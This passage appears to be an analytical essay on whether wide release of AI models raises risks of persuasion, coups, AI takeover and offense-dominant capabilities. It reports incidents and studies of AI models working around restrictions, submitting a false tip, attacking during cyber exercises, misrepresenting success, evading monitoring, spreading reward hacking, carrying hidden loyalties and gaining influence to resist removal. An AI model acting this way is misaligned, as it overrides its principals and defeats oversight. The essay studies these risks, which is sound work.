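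Low exposure explains only part of the tenfold difference. Among people who received the covert argument because of the experiment, the estimated effect was 0.068, about twice as large but still less than a fifth of the open conversation's. Fading probably explains some of the rest, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately. The estimate was 0.14 for people who had a suitable conversation within a day of the final survey, but this figure is less reliable because the researchers did not randomise who had a recent conversation. The remaining difference may be because the covert arguments were shorter, with a median of 54 words about basic income compared with 212 in the open conversation. Taken at face value, these estimates suggest that low exposure, fading and weaker arguments each reduced the effect by a factor of two or three.

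The covert persuasion group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and was slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

People rarely bring up politics with AI. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01%, or roughly 25 conversations, asked for a voting recommendation. But people have so many conversations with AI that even these small shares can involve many people. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports that millions of Americans are turning to AI for election information, and that chatbots have got voting facts wrong and recommended candidates.

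The cost of reaching people also limits how much money AI can save a campaign. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. Generating the arguments costs very little, but the campaign still has to pay to get people to read them.

The field experiment leaves several important cases untested:

- **Undecided voters.** Somebody who asks a chatbot how to vote has provided the opening and may welcome a long answer. Velez and colleagues argue that people who raise politics are likely to be the most engaged and the hardest to persuade, but this seems less true of a person who asks because they can't decide.
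- **Salient issues.** People hold firmer views on abortion or immigration than on basic income, so the same argument would probably achieve less. They might also talk about these subjects more during a crisis or just before an election.
- **Long attachment.** Participants used a research chatbot for three months. Some people have relied on the same commercial assistant for years.
- **Stronger models.** The chatbot ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and the researchers changed only its instructions. A company could train a better model specifically to persuade.

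### Campaigns and governments

Wide access to AI lets small campaigns talk to more voters than their volunteers could reach. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in strongly Republican West Virginia, told CBS News that he was personally "pretty against AI", but his team used chatbots to text voters (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, 2026). Such systems can hold thousands of conversations a day. Some campaigns use them only to record what voters care about, while others also use them to try to change voters' minds.

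Campaigns can also try to influence the answers people get from the chatbots they already use. The technology chief of Run for Something, a liberal-leaning group that encourages people to run for office, said candidates have more control over this than they realise (Marketplace, *Candidates campaign for AI attention*, 2026). This partly avoids the exposure problem, because the voter starts the conversation and may not suspect that a candidate has influenced the answer.

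Withholding the newest model would do little to stop a well-funded persuader, because good substitutes exist. In the *Science* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues took a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, and had a second model choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the GPT-4o of August 2024. Governments and parties could do the same without any developer's permission, but they would need data on which conversations persuade people. The UK AI Security Institute withholds most of its transcripts from the debating contest partly because others could use them to train persuasive models.

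Covert campaigns can seek an audience by joining existing online conversations. In April 2025 Anthropic reported that a customer had used Claude to run more than 100 fake political accounts on social media and to decide when each should comment, like or share. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but nothing they posted went viral. The same month, University of Zurich researchers disclosed that they had posted more than 1,000 AI-written comments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Some were written in the voices of invented people, including a trauma counsellor. The forum's moderators found out only when the researchers told them.

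Anthropic could discover its customer's campaign because the requests passed through its systems. If the customer had used an open-weights model, only the social network could have noticed. For covert campaigns, how a model is released may therefore matter more than how many people have access to it.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is no evidence of AI persuasion in the wild, although every campaign and intelligence agency could use it. The lack of evidence is a good reason to doubt very large effects, since somebody would probably have noticed a ten-point swing, but a much weaker reason to doubt small ones. Polls couldn't detect a shift of 0.2 points, and the people behind a covert campaign try to hide it.

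### A company that steers its own chatbot

In May 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa during conversations about unrelated subjects, including baseball and sinus treatments. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. Users noticed quickly because the claims were so out of place.

To avoid this, a company would have to steer users more subtly, and the field experiment suggests that subtle steering has a weak effect. Raising politics more often or arguing harder would increase both the effect and the risk of discovery. Discovery could then reduce the chatbot's influence. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that people are less persuaded by a chatbot when they think it is politically biased.

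The danger of a company steering the public through its chatbot grows as more people use it, but wide use also makes steering easier to catch. Outsiders can send a public chatbot the same questions every week and look for changes in its answers, which they can't do with a model that only a government department uses. Such audits would detect a bias that affects everyone more easily than one that depends on what the chatbot knows about a particular user.

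The company could also influence a dispute without trying to persuade its users. Hackenburg and colleagues point out, in discussing the contest with debaters, that if both sides rely on the same few models, the developers can tilt the outcome by deciding which positions those models will argue for. The developers would then gain power even if every user had equal access.

### An AI with its own aims

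A misaligned AI could persuade people to act for it before it could act alone. Keeping the model inside the company reduces the number of people it can talk to, but they include the engineers who build its successor and the staff who check whether it is safe. Many of them may work with it all day, which would give it many chances to persuade them. None of the persuasion experiments covers this situation. Specialists may be harder to fool about their own subject, but they increasingly rely on AI for work they don't have time to check.

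Broad deployment would give such an AI many more people to influence, some of whom would be attached to it. *Risks from AI persuasion*, a forum essay written when GPT-3 was the leading language model, argues that an AI companion or assistant would have the time for each person that human persuaders lack. It might influence people the way an opinionated partner does. The essay also argues that persuasion that fades can still have a lasting effect, provided people trust the AI more than other sources and come back before the effect wears off. If so, the rapid fading in the experiments is less reassuring for people who talk to the same AI every day.

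Users can become strongly attached to an AI model, as many did to GPT-4o. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users objected that the company restored it for paying customers within days. Users campaigned for it again before OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day by then, but since ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, that was probably several hundred thousand people.

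The first campaign is good evidence that attached users can change a company's decision about which model to run, but not that GPT-4o persuaded them to protest. Some users regarded it as a friend, while others preferred its writing or had built their work around it. But a misaligned AI with a similar following would have people willing to oppose its removal, whether or not it had tried to recruit them.

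### Whether rival persuaders cancel out

If everyone has persuasive AI, opposing campaigns might cancel each other out. There is some evidence for this from the conspiracy experiments, in which Costello and colleagues found that a later correction could reverse the effect of a conversation promoting a theory. The possibility of cancelling out is also an argument for broad deployment, since limited access might leave one side unable to respond.

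Equal access to a model does not guarantee equal influence. Suppose each conversation moves a listener 10 points towards the side that arranged it. If two parties each reach 20% of voters, the average effect is zero. If one party can afford to reach 20% and the other only 5%, opinion shifts by (0.20 − 0.05) × 10 = 1.5 points towards the richer party, even though both use the same model. If both reach 20% but the developer has made the model half as persuasive for one of them, opinion shifts by 0.20 × (10 − 5) = 1 point towards the other. The example assumes that the effects of conversations add up, whereas a rich party would probably find that each extra voter costs more to reach.

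A correction also has to reach the person who heard the original claim. Someone who asks one chatbot about everything may never see another chatbot's answers, so competition between developers protects people only if they use several chatbots or hear when one is wrong.

Even when the average effect is zero, other effects remain. Two campaigns that each mobilise their own supporters may leave an election result unchanged, but they will produce more donations, petitions and perhaps unrest. A voter who hears both sides could keep the same opinion and still come to believe false claims from each.

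Whether society becomes more divided depends on more than competition. *Polarization by Design (2025)* presents a mathematical model of a single elite that needs majority support for its policies but doesn't know which policies it will want later. This elite benefits from an evenly divided public, because it can then win a majority for either side by persuading very few people. As persuasion gets cheaper, the elite divides the public faster. The result depends on the elite being able to shape opinion almost at will, and the field experiment gives reason to doubt that any chatbot yet makes this possible.

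### Persuasion in company safety frameworks

AI companies have disagreed about whether their safety frameworks should cover persuasion as a severe risk. In April 2025, OpenAI removed it from the categories that its Preparedness Framework tracks, saying it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. That September, Google DeepMind added a threshold to its own framework for models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically in high-stakes situations. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that companies signing its safety chapter must assess.

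OpenAI's approach makes sense for mass campaigns, because closing accounts reduces their reach. It offers less protection against a model that influences a few important people inside the company, and a capability threshold would be more useful in that case. Velez and colleagues recommend that evaluations also measure how often persuasive content reaches people in ordinary use. The developer of a hosted model has the records to measure this, but nobody has complete records for open-weight models.

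## Whether wide access makes takeover easier, by people or by AIs

Persuasion alone rarely gives anyone control of a country. Someone trying to seize power illegitimately also needs soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate. If AI could do those people's jobs, a takeover might need only a handful of people, or none if the AI acted for itself.

### Why coups have needed many people

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that even dictators depend on people who can refuse them. One or two refusals may not be enough to stop a leader. In 1973 President Nixon's attorney general and deputy attorney general both left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal, but the next official in line dismissed him. Refusal protects a country best when a leader needs many people's help and many of them would refuse.

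A very small group can carry out a coup. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. Such small forces can win only if the rest of the army does not intervene. In mature democracies, most soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be too, so a plotter has to expect resistance.

AI could remove both obstacles. Robots could supply the force, and if they had also replaced the soldiers who might intervene, the plotter would have nobody left to win over. Afterwards, AI could do the work of people who went on strike. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that running Amazon or invading a country also requires a great many people to cooperate, which limits how far anyone can get with a project that most people find abhorrent.

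Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could have enough chips for about 10²³ calculations a second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, because nobody knows how much computing a brain does. If AI used computing as efficiently as the brain does, the company could run between 10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 1 million and 10²³ ÷ 10¹³ = 10 billion human-level workers.

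The argument concerns AI that outperforms top human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. The models of 2025 were far from this level. Davidson and colleagues describe three things that would make a coup with such AI more likely: AI that obeys one leader, AI with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the best systems. Wide release affects each differently.

### AI that obeys one leader

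A president might insist that military AI obey him because he is commander-in-chief. If the army trains its robots to follow both the law and the president without settling which comes first, the robots might carry out some illegal orders, including orders that help him stay in power. Officials would find this hard to prevent, because a president has legitimate authority over the army, and the army could rush the robots into service during a war. It is also unclear what an AI should do when a president and a court disagree about what the law requires.

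Whether an army's robots obey a president who cancels an election depends on how they were trained and who can command them, so giving the public a similar model makes little difference. Lawyers and reporters could test how the public model responds to unlawful orders, but the military version may have been trained differently.

Open weights could make takeover easier, because a government can retrain its own copy to obey its leader without asking anyone. A company that sells access to a hosted model can write limits into the contract, and the government can't change those on its own. Davidson and colleagues recommend such limits, along with a rule that no single person may command enough military AI to stage a coup. They also want armies to buy from several developers. Wide release might make that easier by helping more companies catch up with the leading developer.

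### AI with hidden loyalties

An AI has a secret loyalty if it appears to serve its users but actually works for somebody else. Davidson and colleagues worry most about the heads of AI companies. A chief executive could have each generation of the company's internal AI build loyalty to themselves into the next, until the government or the army is using a system with that loyalty.

In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) judge that current models lack the intelligence, independence and awareness of their own situation needed to scheme on someone's behalf, but that later models may soon have them. People can already tamper with models more crudely, by making them misbehave only in response to a particular trigger.

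This is the hardest case for supporters of release, because release also spreads the compromised model. Banerjee and Aarne describe a fictional scenario, set in 2028, in which a foreign intelligence service tampers with a coding agent before its developer releases it. Within weeks millions of programmers are using the agent, and banks, defence contractors and government agencies are running the faulty code it writes. The developer discovers the problem nine months later, when nobody can tell the safe code from the rest. If the developer had kept the agent to itself, the damage would have fallen mostly on the developer, though its later models might have inherited the fault.

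On the other hand, release gives many more people a chance to notice something odd. If 10,000 people each have an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of noticing, the chance that at least one does is 63%, and with a million people it is almost certain. But if the loyalty affects the AI's behaviour only inside a defence ministry, the public cannot notice it.

The experiments so far suggest that users would usually miss a secret loyalty. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models of three sizes in which researchers had planted such loyalties. Auditors who could see only the models' answers rarely found the loyalties, even when they knew whom the model served. Monitoring the training data, however, reliably identified the tampered examples. Davidson and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which teams with access to the training data found a model's hidden objective,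 while a team that could only question the model did not.

Open weights would let the public examine the model's internals, but not the data it learned from. For this fault, giving a few auditors the training data would probably achieve more than giving everyone the model.

Other companies' models offer another protection, because a ministry that uses AI from several developers can have the systems check one another if their abilities are similar. If one project is far ahead, nobody else has the expertise to audit it, and its own audit gives little assurance because the AI carrying it out may share the loyalty. Releasing a compromised model therefore probably makes a coup easier, while releasing a sound one makes it harder because it helps others keep up. The people deciding on a release may not know whether the model is compromised.

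### Exclusive access

Davidson and colleagues' third concern is that a few people will have capabilities that nobody else has. Wide release addresses this concern most directly. If everyone had the same capabilities, a small group would find it hard to take over a country, because others could keep it in check. Differences in computing power weaken that check, because people with more computing power can run the same model more and get more done.

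Release also does less to reduce exclusive access inside a company, because staff often use versions with few safeguards that the public doesn't get. Today many researchers need those versions for their work, so many people know what the versions can do. Once AI does the research, the company's leaders might be the only people with access to them.

Davidson and colleagues would not release everything. They recommend different treatment for different capabilities:

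| Capability | Who should have it |
|---|---|
| Military research | Few people, with several government bodies overseeing them |
| Hacking | People who secure critical systems first, then wider use |
| AI research | The company's employees and outside auditors |
| Strategic advice | The public if possible, and otherwise staff, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments |

A single model may have all four capabilities, so following this recommendation depends on safeguards that can separate them. Anthropic's division between Fable and Mythos does this for some kinds of security work. Strategic advice would be harder to divide, because someone planning an election campaign and someone planning to weaken a court may make similar requests.

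Critics of release worry that it would also help outsiders, such as a group of army officers or a militia that could never have hired expert planners. But Davidson and colleagues think the greatest danger comes from heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies, who are likely to have the best AI whatever the public gets. Release helps weaker groups attempt a takeover, but it also reduces the advantage of the strongest ones. That seems worthwhile for strategic advice, but it would not be for any capability that lets a small group win on its own, such as hacking an army's robots before anyone has secured them.

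A human coup could also turn into an AI takeover. Someone who replaces soldiers and officials with AI has to trust that AI, and Davidson and colleagues think it might later seize power for itself if it is secretly misaligned.

### Why guarding only the release may be too late

*Beware delaying public deployment* comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario of how AI might develop. Its argument about AI takeover goes like this:

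1. A company uses an AI internally to build a more capable successor.
2. The company releases the successor. If the successor wants to take over and is able to, it does. Otherwise the company uses it to build the next model, and the cycle repeats.
3. The takeover happens after a release, but the AI that did the research has already shaped the released model's goals.
4. By the time a model capable of takeover exists, people probably can't keep it from being released.
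5. Safety work should therefore concentrate on the internal AI, before it takes over the research.

In *AI 2027*, an AI called Agent-4 fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor, Agent-5. By December the company's leaders and the government defer to Agent-5. A descendant of Agent-5 kills off humanity in 2030, but people would have had to act before Agent-4 controlled the research to prevent this.

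The third step depends on how much of the work people still do. An AI that only runs experiments for researchers has limited influence over its successor's goals, but one that also chooses the training data, writes the tests and interprets the results could have a great deal, even unintentionally. Anthropic has described test cases in which models went against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model or influence an evaluation. These cases suggest that such interference is possible but don't show how often it would happen in real research.

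For the fourth step, the essay gives several reasons people might fail to hold the model back. It might appear safe or win the political argument about its own release. Competition might make it too valuable to withhold. It might escape, or somebody might steal it. None of these is certain, but a company would have to deal with all of them at once.

Even if all five steps are right, they are only a reason to control internal use, not to give the public the model sooner, since a company could supervise its internal AI strictly and still delay release. The case for earlier release also assumes that people outside the company would use their access to recognise the danger and act on it. In *AI 2027* they don't get the chance, because only the company and a few senior officials see how fast AI is improving, while the public's models are months behind.

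The essay therefore proposes releasing the most capable research models before using them for research, so that their faults might show up where mistakes matter less. This order is sensible if the models can't do much harm in public, but dangerous otherwise.

The essay also concedes that an AI would need to be more capable to take over from inside a company than after a release. Suppose, on an invented scale, that an AI could take over at 100 points once released, but only at 130 from inside the company. The company could then safely keep a 110-point model internally but could not safely release it. If its models improve by 10 points a month, withholding them provides at most three months of safety, the time they take to go from 100 to 130. If AI doubles the speed of research, that falls to six weeks.

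Withholding the AI is worthwhile in this example if the company uses those weeks to correct the AI's goals, or stops building successors. If the company carries on as before, it still reaches 130 points, and fewer outsiders know about the danger. According to the essay, companies are very unlikely to keep such an AI from the public indefinitely, and controlling internal use earlier is more promising.

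### What release gives a misaligned AI

A misaligned AI that can't yet take over would benefit from being released. It would run in more copies, and customers would let those copies use their email, files, software and money. It could earn an income for its users, who would then want to keep it. People might also become attached to it, as many did to GPT-4o.

A company's internal AI already has some of these advantages. The company may run a huge number of copies for research and give them access to its code and computers, which would probably help the AI influence the next model more than access to a million customers' inboxes would. Releasing the AI mainly gives it a presence in organisations that the developer doesn't control. Many of these organisations have begun to rely on AI. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64% of US federal employees said they used it daily or several times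 a week.

If the company released the weights, copies could run anywhere. Even if every government agreed that the model was dangerous, nobody could be sure they had found every copy.

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described how an AI might build up influence without doing anything alarming. Developers train AI by keeping whatever performs well. An AI that seeks influence has good reason to perform well, because people give more responsibility to systems that do. It might make money for its owners, or give sensible policy advice so that more people consult it. Testing for good behaviour wouldn't necessarily help, because the AI would have the same reason to behave well in the tests.

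Christiano thought it very plausible that training would produce such an AI by default, though he didn't claim to know how often. One reason he gave for hope was that developers change models gradually, so a model might learn roughly the right goals before it is sophisticated enough to gain anything by pretending.

### How widely used systems could fail together

In Christiano's account, disaster comes when society relies on so many automated systems that it couldn't recover if they failed together. A shock such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack creates unfamiliar conditions in which a few systems behave badly. Their failures make conditions stranger for the rest, so more systems fail. AIs that seek influence then have less reason to cooperate, because they gain more by controlling what is left afterwards.

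Failures are more likely to coincide when everybody uses the same model. Suppose ten power companies each rely on an AI that has a 1% chance of failing in a severe storm. If the failures are independent, the chance that five or more systems fail in the same storm is about one in 40 million. If all ten companies use one model, and the same conditions make it fail everywhere, the chance is 1%. The average number of failures per storm is 0.1 in both cases, so a regulator who looked only at the average would see no difference.

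Wide release of one dominant model therefore raises this danger, but wide release of several different ones might not. Withholding a model from the public wouldn't remove the danger if the power companies got it through limited access. The danger also depends on which systems a country can't do without, and whether it can still run them another way. Christiano thought that reducing this dependence might be very expensive.

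Wide use produces small failures in public, which can warn people before a large one. But Christiano pointed out that if people handle each small failure well, they may never see a medium-sized one that convinces them to do more.

His account assumed fairly broad deployment and gradual progress. If progress is very fast, he expected much the same problem to occur inside a single AI company. If a company relies on one model to write its code, monitor its systems and test its next model, all three could fail together.

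### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose control without any AI seizing it. Christiano's essay begins by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from those that aren't. It is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and easier to persuade voters than to help them work out what they want. AI can try far more strategies than people can, so it will probably improve much faster at the measurable goals than at the others. Reported crime could fall for years while the police got better at discouraging complaints.

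Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend Hadshar's point that people lose leverage when nobody needs their work. Culture has also needed people, since it spread only if they passed it on. They argue that as AI takes over people's roles in the economy, government and culture, institutions can do well while serving people less. Each change also makes the others harder to resist. For example, companies that depend less on workers can spend their profits lobbying governments that depend less on taxpayers.

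No AI needs a hidden goal for this to happen, and each step may be legal and popular. It is therefore not a takeover in the sense of an illegitimate seizure of power, although people could end up with as little control as they would after one.

As with jobs, wide release could speed this up, although it also lets ordinary people use AI to defend their interests. An organisation that doesn't replace people with AI may lose to one that does, so even people who dislike the overall result have a reason to join in. Withholding the best models would slow this down but would give the companies that have them a larger advantage. People could still use elections and laws to keep certain roles for themselves, which is easier while those institutions depend on people.

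### What the incidents and experiments of 2026 show

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes unintended actions that Claude took on real websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, accessed data that should have required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

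One of the forms went to the Philadelphia police. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 the model filled in a form on a site about unsolved murders, indicating it might have information about a case. The site marked the message as spam, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them 81 days later. Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given.

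None of these cases shows a model seeking power or pursuing a goal of its own, though a model that breaks a rule to finish a small task might break more serious rules to finish a large one. The cases are better evidence that danger can arise without public release. All of them happened during evaluations or internal use, so restricting a model to the company doesn't keep its actions inside the company.

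Anthropic had earlier examined incidents it considered significantly more severe, in which Claude took offensive actions during cybersecurity exercises. When researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of harm and still attacked. But each incident involved a single copy of Claude trying to solve the exercise it had been given, and in some cases it tried to stop. Claude didn't coordinate with other agents or hide what it had done. An AI takeover would almost certainly involve both coordination and concealment, so their absence is mildly reassuring, although Anthropic was judging its own model.

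Outsiders have measured misbehaviour in models that are already public. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. The agent severely misrepresented its success in about 2% of sessions and severely evaded monitoring in about 2%. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved work. These rates are low, but a 2% rate would mean 20,000 sessions a day for a service with a million daily sessions.

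Other experiments are relevant to whether AI systems could misbehave together. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test. They could pass it only by cheating, which their instructions forbade, but they could also report the fault. In one experiment, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone, 94% cheated when they saw that a teammate had cheated and the system had accepted the work, and 4% cheated when they saw only honest work.

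Rejecting cheats only partly deterred the agents who saw them. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated. Vaid also planted one cheat in each of several networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. The share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, the share was 12% after those three rounds.

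This supports part of Christiano's account, since the agents misbehaved together without a common plan. They copied a cheat that worked and apparently took its acceptance as permission. But writing code just to pass a faulty test is very different from seizing a power station. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem. When the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 of them followed the rules.

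The choice of model also made a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. A network that mixed models might therefore interrupt the spread, although these experiments didn't test that. Agents read each other's work within a company, and agents belonging to different customers do the same when they share public code. Release creates more opportunities for this kind of copying, but it also makes the agents more varied if customers choose different models.

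### Who could stop a takeover

Suppose an American company finishes an AI that can do almost all of the company's research. In one case, the company keeps the AI to itself for six months and uses it to build successors. In the other, it offers the AI to the public as a hosted service the day its own staff start using it.

If AI improves at twice its earlier pace, as METR estimated for Anthropic, a six-month lead equals a year of progress at the earlier pace. That lead could represent much more progress once AI does all the research. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the first four months after that point have a 40% chance of bringing three years of progress, roughly the difference between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. At that pace, a six-month lead would equal four and a half years of progress.

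| Who might intervene | Six-month internal lead | Public release on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| The company's staff | Can refuse, warn others or switch the AI off, if they still have access | The same, and outsiders can check some of what they report |
| Rival developers | Too far behind to audit the AI | Can study it and use it to catch up |
| The president and federal agencies | Can order a shutdown if they know enough | The same, with more independent advice |
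| Congress and the courts | Depend on what the company or the president tells them | Can question both with AI of similar quality |
| The armed forces | May have only one supplier at the frontier | More likely to have several suppliers |
| Journalists and the public | Probably unaware of the danger | Can find faults and demand action |

If the company's chief executive plotted to take power during a six-month lead, the employees would be the main safeguard, and they would become a weaker one as AI replaced them. The president could order the AI shut down, but someone would have to tell him about the plot, and he might prefer to join it. Congress and the courts are slow. Davidson and colleagues note that antitrust cases often take years, and new laws can too. If nobody inside the company speaks up in the first few months, it is hard to see who would stop the executive.

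If the company releases the model on the first day, more people know what the AI can do, and the executive's advisers are less superior to everyone else's. Rival companies can help the army check its systems. But the executive still has more computing power and a version with fewer safeguards, and can start building the next model the same day. If each new model takes two months, the company is ahead again two months later, unless it releases that one promptly too.

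If the president is the plotter, early release makes less difference. Opponents would have better legal and strategic advice, but they couldn't cancel the president's orders to an automated army. Stopping those orders would depend on how many people had to approve them, and on whether the army had kept enough human soldiers who might refuse to carry them out.

Now suppose nobody is plotting but the AI itself is misaligned. During a six-month lead, the staff can cut the AI's access or shut down the company's computers, and few outsiders depend on it. But the staff have to notice the problem first, and the AI does much of the work they would use to find it. If they miss it, the public eventually gets a much more capable successor with similar goals.

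After a public release, many more people could discover the fault, and the developer could still withdraw the AI, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 after three days. Withdrawing it after a year would be harder, because hospitals and companies would rely on it and some users would fight to keep it.

Early release is therefore safer against a plotting executive, provided that defenders have already secured the army and other critical systems. Against a misaligned AI, it is safer only while the AI is too weak to take over once the public can use it. A company that wasn't sure the AI was too weak could give it to rival developers, auditors, judges and members of Congress from both parties during the six months. These thousands of people include most of those with the authority or expertise to intervene. But the company or the president would probably choose who got access, and either might be the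 one who needed to be stopped.

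## When a capability favours attackers over defenders

Giving everyone the same AI protects people only if defenders can use it to offset what attackers gain from it. When a capability is offense-dominant, defenders can't do this with similar resources.

A "dangerous" capability can cause serious harm, and a "dual-use" one has both harmful and beneficial uses. People often use these words for capabilities that favour attackers, but neither word means that. Skill at finding software flaws is both dangerous and dual-use, but it doesn't favour attackers if the software's owners can find and fix the flaws before anyone exploits them. Imitating voices may do less damage per attack and still favour attackers, because people everywhere recognise one another by voice and a software update can't change that habit. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*,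 describe criminals who used AI to fake a chief executive's voice on the phone.

### Measuring the balance

Scholars of international relations usually express the balance as a ratio of costs. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, compare the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defences, the ratio is 3 to 1.

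Suppose a new capability lowers that ratio to 2 to 1. Attacking still costs more than defending, but the capability is offense-dominant because it has helped attackers more. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), a mathematical model of AI in cybersecurity, measures this kind of change. It divides the insecurity that one more unit of offensive AI creates by the insecurity that one more unit of defensive AI removes. A result above 1 means attackers get more than defenders from the same investment.

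*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) doubts that it is useful to ask whether the balance favours attackers or defenders, since people should push it towards defence either way. That is sensible advice for somebody building defences, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know which side the balance favours.

### Why the balance can change with investment

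*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows that the balance between attack and defence can shift even when both sides increase their spending by the same proportion. It gives the example of a wall along half a border, which does little good because attackers can go around it. Extending the wall along the whole border makes it much more than twice as useful.

They apply the idea to software. Suppose a program has 10 flaws, attackers and defenders search for them independently, and a flaw is useful to attackers only if defenders haven't found it. If each side finds three, on average 2.1 of the attackers' three will be useful (3 × 7/10).

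| Flaws each side finds | Flaws that only attackers know, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 |

More searching helps attackers at first and defenders later. AI that makes searching easier for everyone has the same effect, so a model could favour attackers this year but not in a few years.

The calculation is too favourable to defenders in two ways. It assumes that they fix every flaw as soon as they find it, and that nobody adds new flaws, although programmers now produce code much faster than they did a year ago. But it also assumes that the two sides find flaws independently. If both use the same model, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which leaves attackers with fewer that defenders don't know about. This is a reason for defenders to have whatever model attackers have.

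Some conflicts never reach the point where more investment favours defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe think missile defence is probably one of them. If each interceptor misses 10% of the time, one missile gets through on average when ten are fired against ten interceptors, and ten get through when a hundred are fired against a hundred.

### Whether publishing knowledge helps attackers or defenders

In 2019 OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake text. Critics borrowed their arguments from computer security, where researchers usually publish a software flaw after giving the maker time to fix it. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile.

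Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publishing practices that work for software flaws may not work for AI. How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. How much it helps defenders depends on the same two things, and also on how many people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to install everywhere.

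Software does well on these tests because programmers can often write a fix within weeks and send it out over the internet. Locks do badly. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems that many large buildings use, and the only complete remedy was to replace the systems. Nuclear engineering does even worse, since the design of a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help its neighbours defend against one.

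Publishing a discovery helps moderately skilled attackers most, because the most skilled could have made it themselves and the least skilled can't use it. Releasing working code lets less skilled people use the discovery too, and releasing a model's weights helps people who couldn't afford to train the model. An AI agent that carries out the work itself makes the discovery usable by even more people.

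Shevlane and Dafoe reject the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. This is a good rule for a field that can agree on a decision, but a single developer whose rivals won't follow still has to consider whether others will release a substitute.

### Bostrom's easy nuclear weapons

Making a nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had instead discovered how to make one from glass, metal and a battery. Governments might try to keep the method secret, but scientists elsewhere would rediscover it, and governments couldn't confiscate all the glass or metal. Some people would use the method, and Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably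 not survive.

The argument relies on what Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would cause mass destruction even if they had to sacrifice a great deal to do it. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

The more destructive a weapon is, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilisation. Bostrom thinks most cities might escape destruction if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb. But if the same effort could produce a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, he would expect civilisation to last only a few years.

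Giving everyone a capability that favours attackers offers no protection. Owning a bomb doesn't stop someone else from using theirs, and the threat of retaliation doesn't deter people who are willing to die. Keeping the capability from most of the people who would misuse it wouldn't be enough either. Bostrom suggests that halving their number might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether a catastrophe would take one attacker or thousands.

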